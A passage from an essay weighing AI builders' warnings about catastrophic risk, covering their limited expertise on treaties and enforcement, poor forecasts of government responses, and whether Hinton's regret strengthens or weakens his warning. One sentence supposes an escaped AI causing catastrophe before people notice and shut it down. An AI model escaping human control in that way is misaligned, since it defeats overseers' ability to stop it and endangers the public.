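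Builders know a lot about how fast models are improving, whether developers can predict what the models will do, and whether a safe method is close. They have no special knowledge of whether China would honour a treaty, whether inspectors would abuse their powers, or how much people would lose by waiting for new medicines. Someone who has negotiated or enforced an arms control agreement is a better source on most of these questions. Builders can still help with the technical parts of a ban, such as how much computation a dangerous model needs and how quickly better algorithms would make a limit obsolete.

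Even the first claim is only partly technical. Whether an escaped AI would cause a catastrophe depends partly on how quickly people would notice it and shut it down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, sceptics and worried specialists disagreed about how well society would respond.

Builders have a poor record of predicting how governments will respond to AI, and they have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Leahy said in 2021 that nothing could be done to stop models from growing, but two years later politicians were discussing extinction in public. Coxon assumed that governments would step in when it mattered, but within days of his resignation, Trump was saying that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and China was accusing American executives of fearmongering.

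The builders' change of mind could therefore reasonably raise a reader's estimate of the danger a good deal, but their confidence in a ban much less. The higher estimate may still be enough to support a ban, because greater danger justifies more drastic measures, but the reader would need other evidence that a ban would work.

### Regret

When Hinton left Google, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This is probably true. Other people were working on neural networks by 2012, and the field might have reached much the same place a few years later.

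The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway is less convincing as an excuse, because anybody at a frontier laboratory can use it today. Hinton rejects it when Anthropic argues for continuing in case China gets there first. He could reply that, unlike Anthropic, he didn't know where the work would lead. That is a strong defence for most of his career, but a weaker one for the years after his 2015 conversation with Bostrom, when he already doubted that people could stay in control.

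Having helped build AI does little to weaken a person's warning about it. A doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking, and people who complain that Hinton helped cause the problem mostly accept that the problem exists. A fairer objection is that he misjudged the danger for decades, by his own account, and could be misjudging it again. That is a reason to trust his arguments more than his estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

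Having helped build AI makes a person's warning stronger in one way. Bengio says that researchers look away from the danger because they want to see their work as good, so a researcher who acknowledges the danger has overcome a strong motive to deny it. But guilt can make the warning less reliable. Someone who feels responsible for a possible disaster may find it easier to imagine, and speaking out may feel like making amends. Hinton says he feels a duty to use his reputation for the cause, which is admirable but makes it harder for him to conclude that he was wrong to worry.
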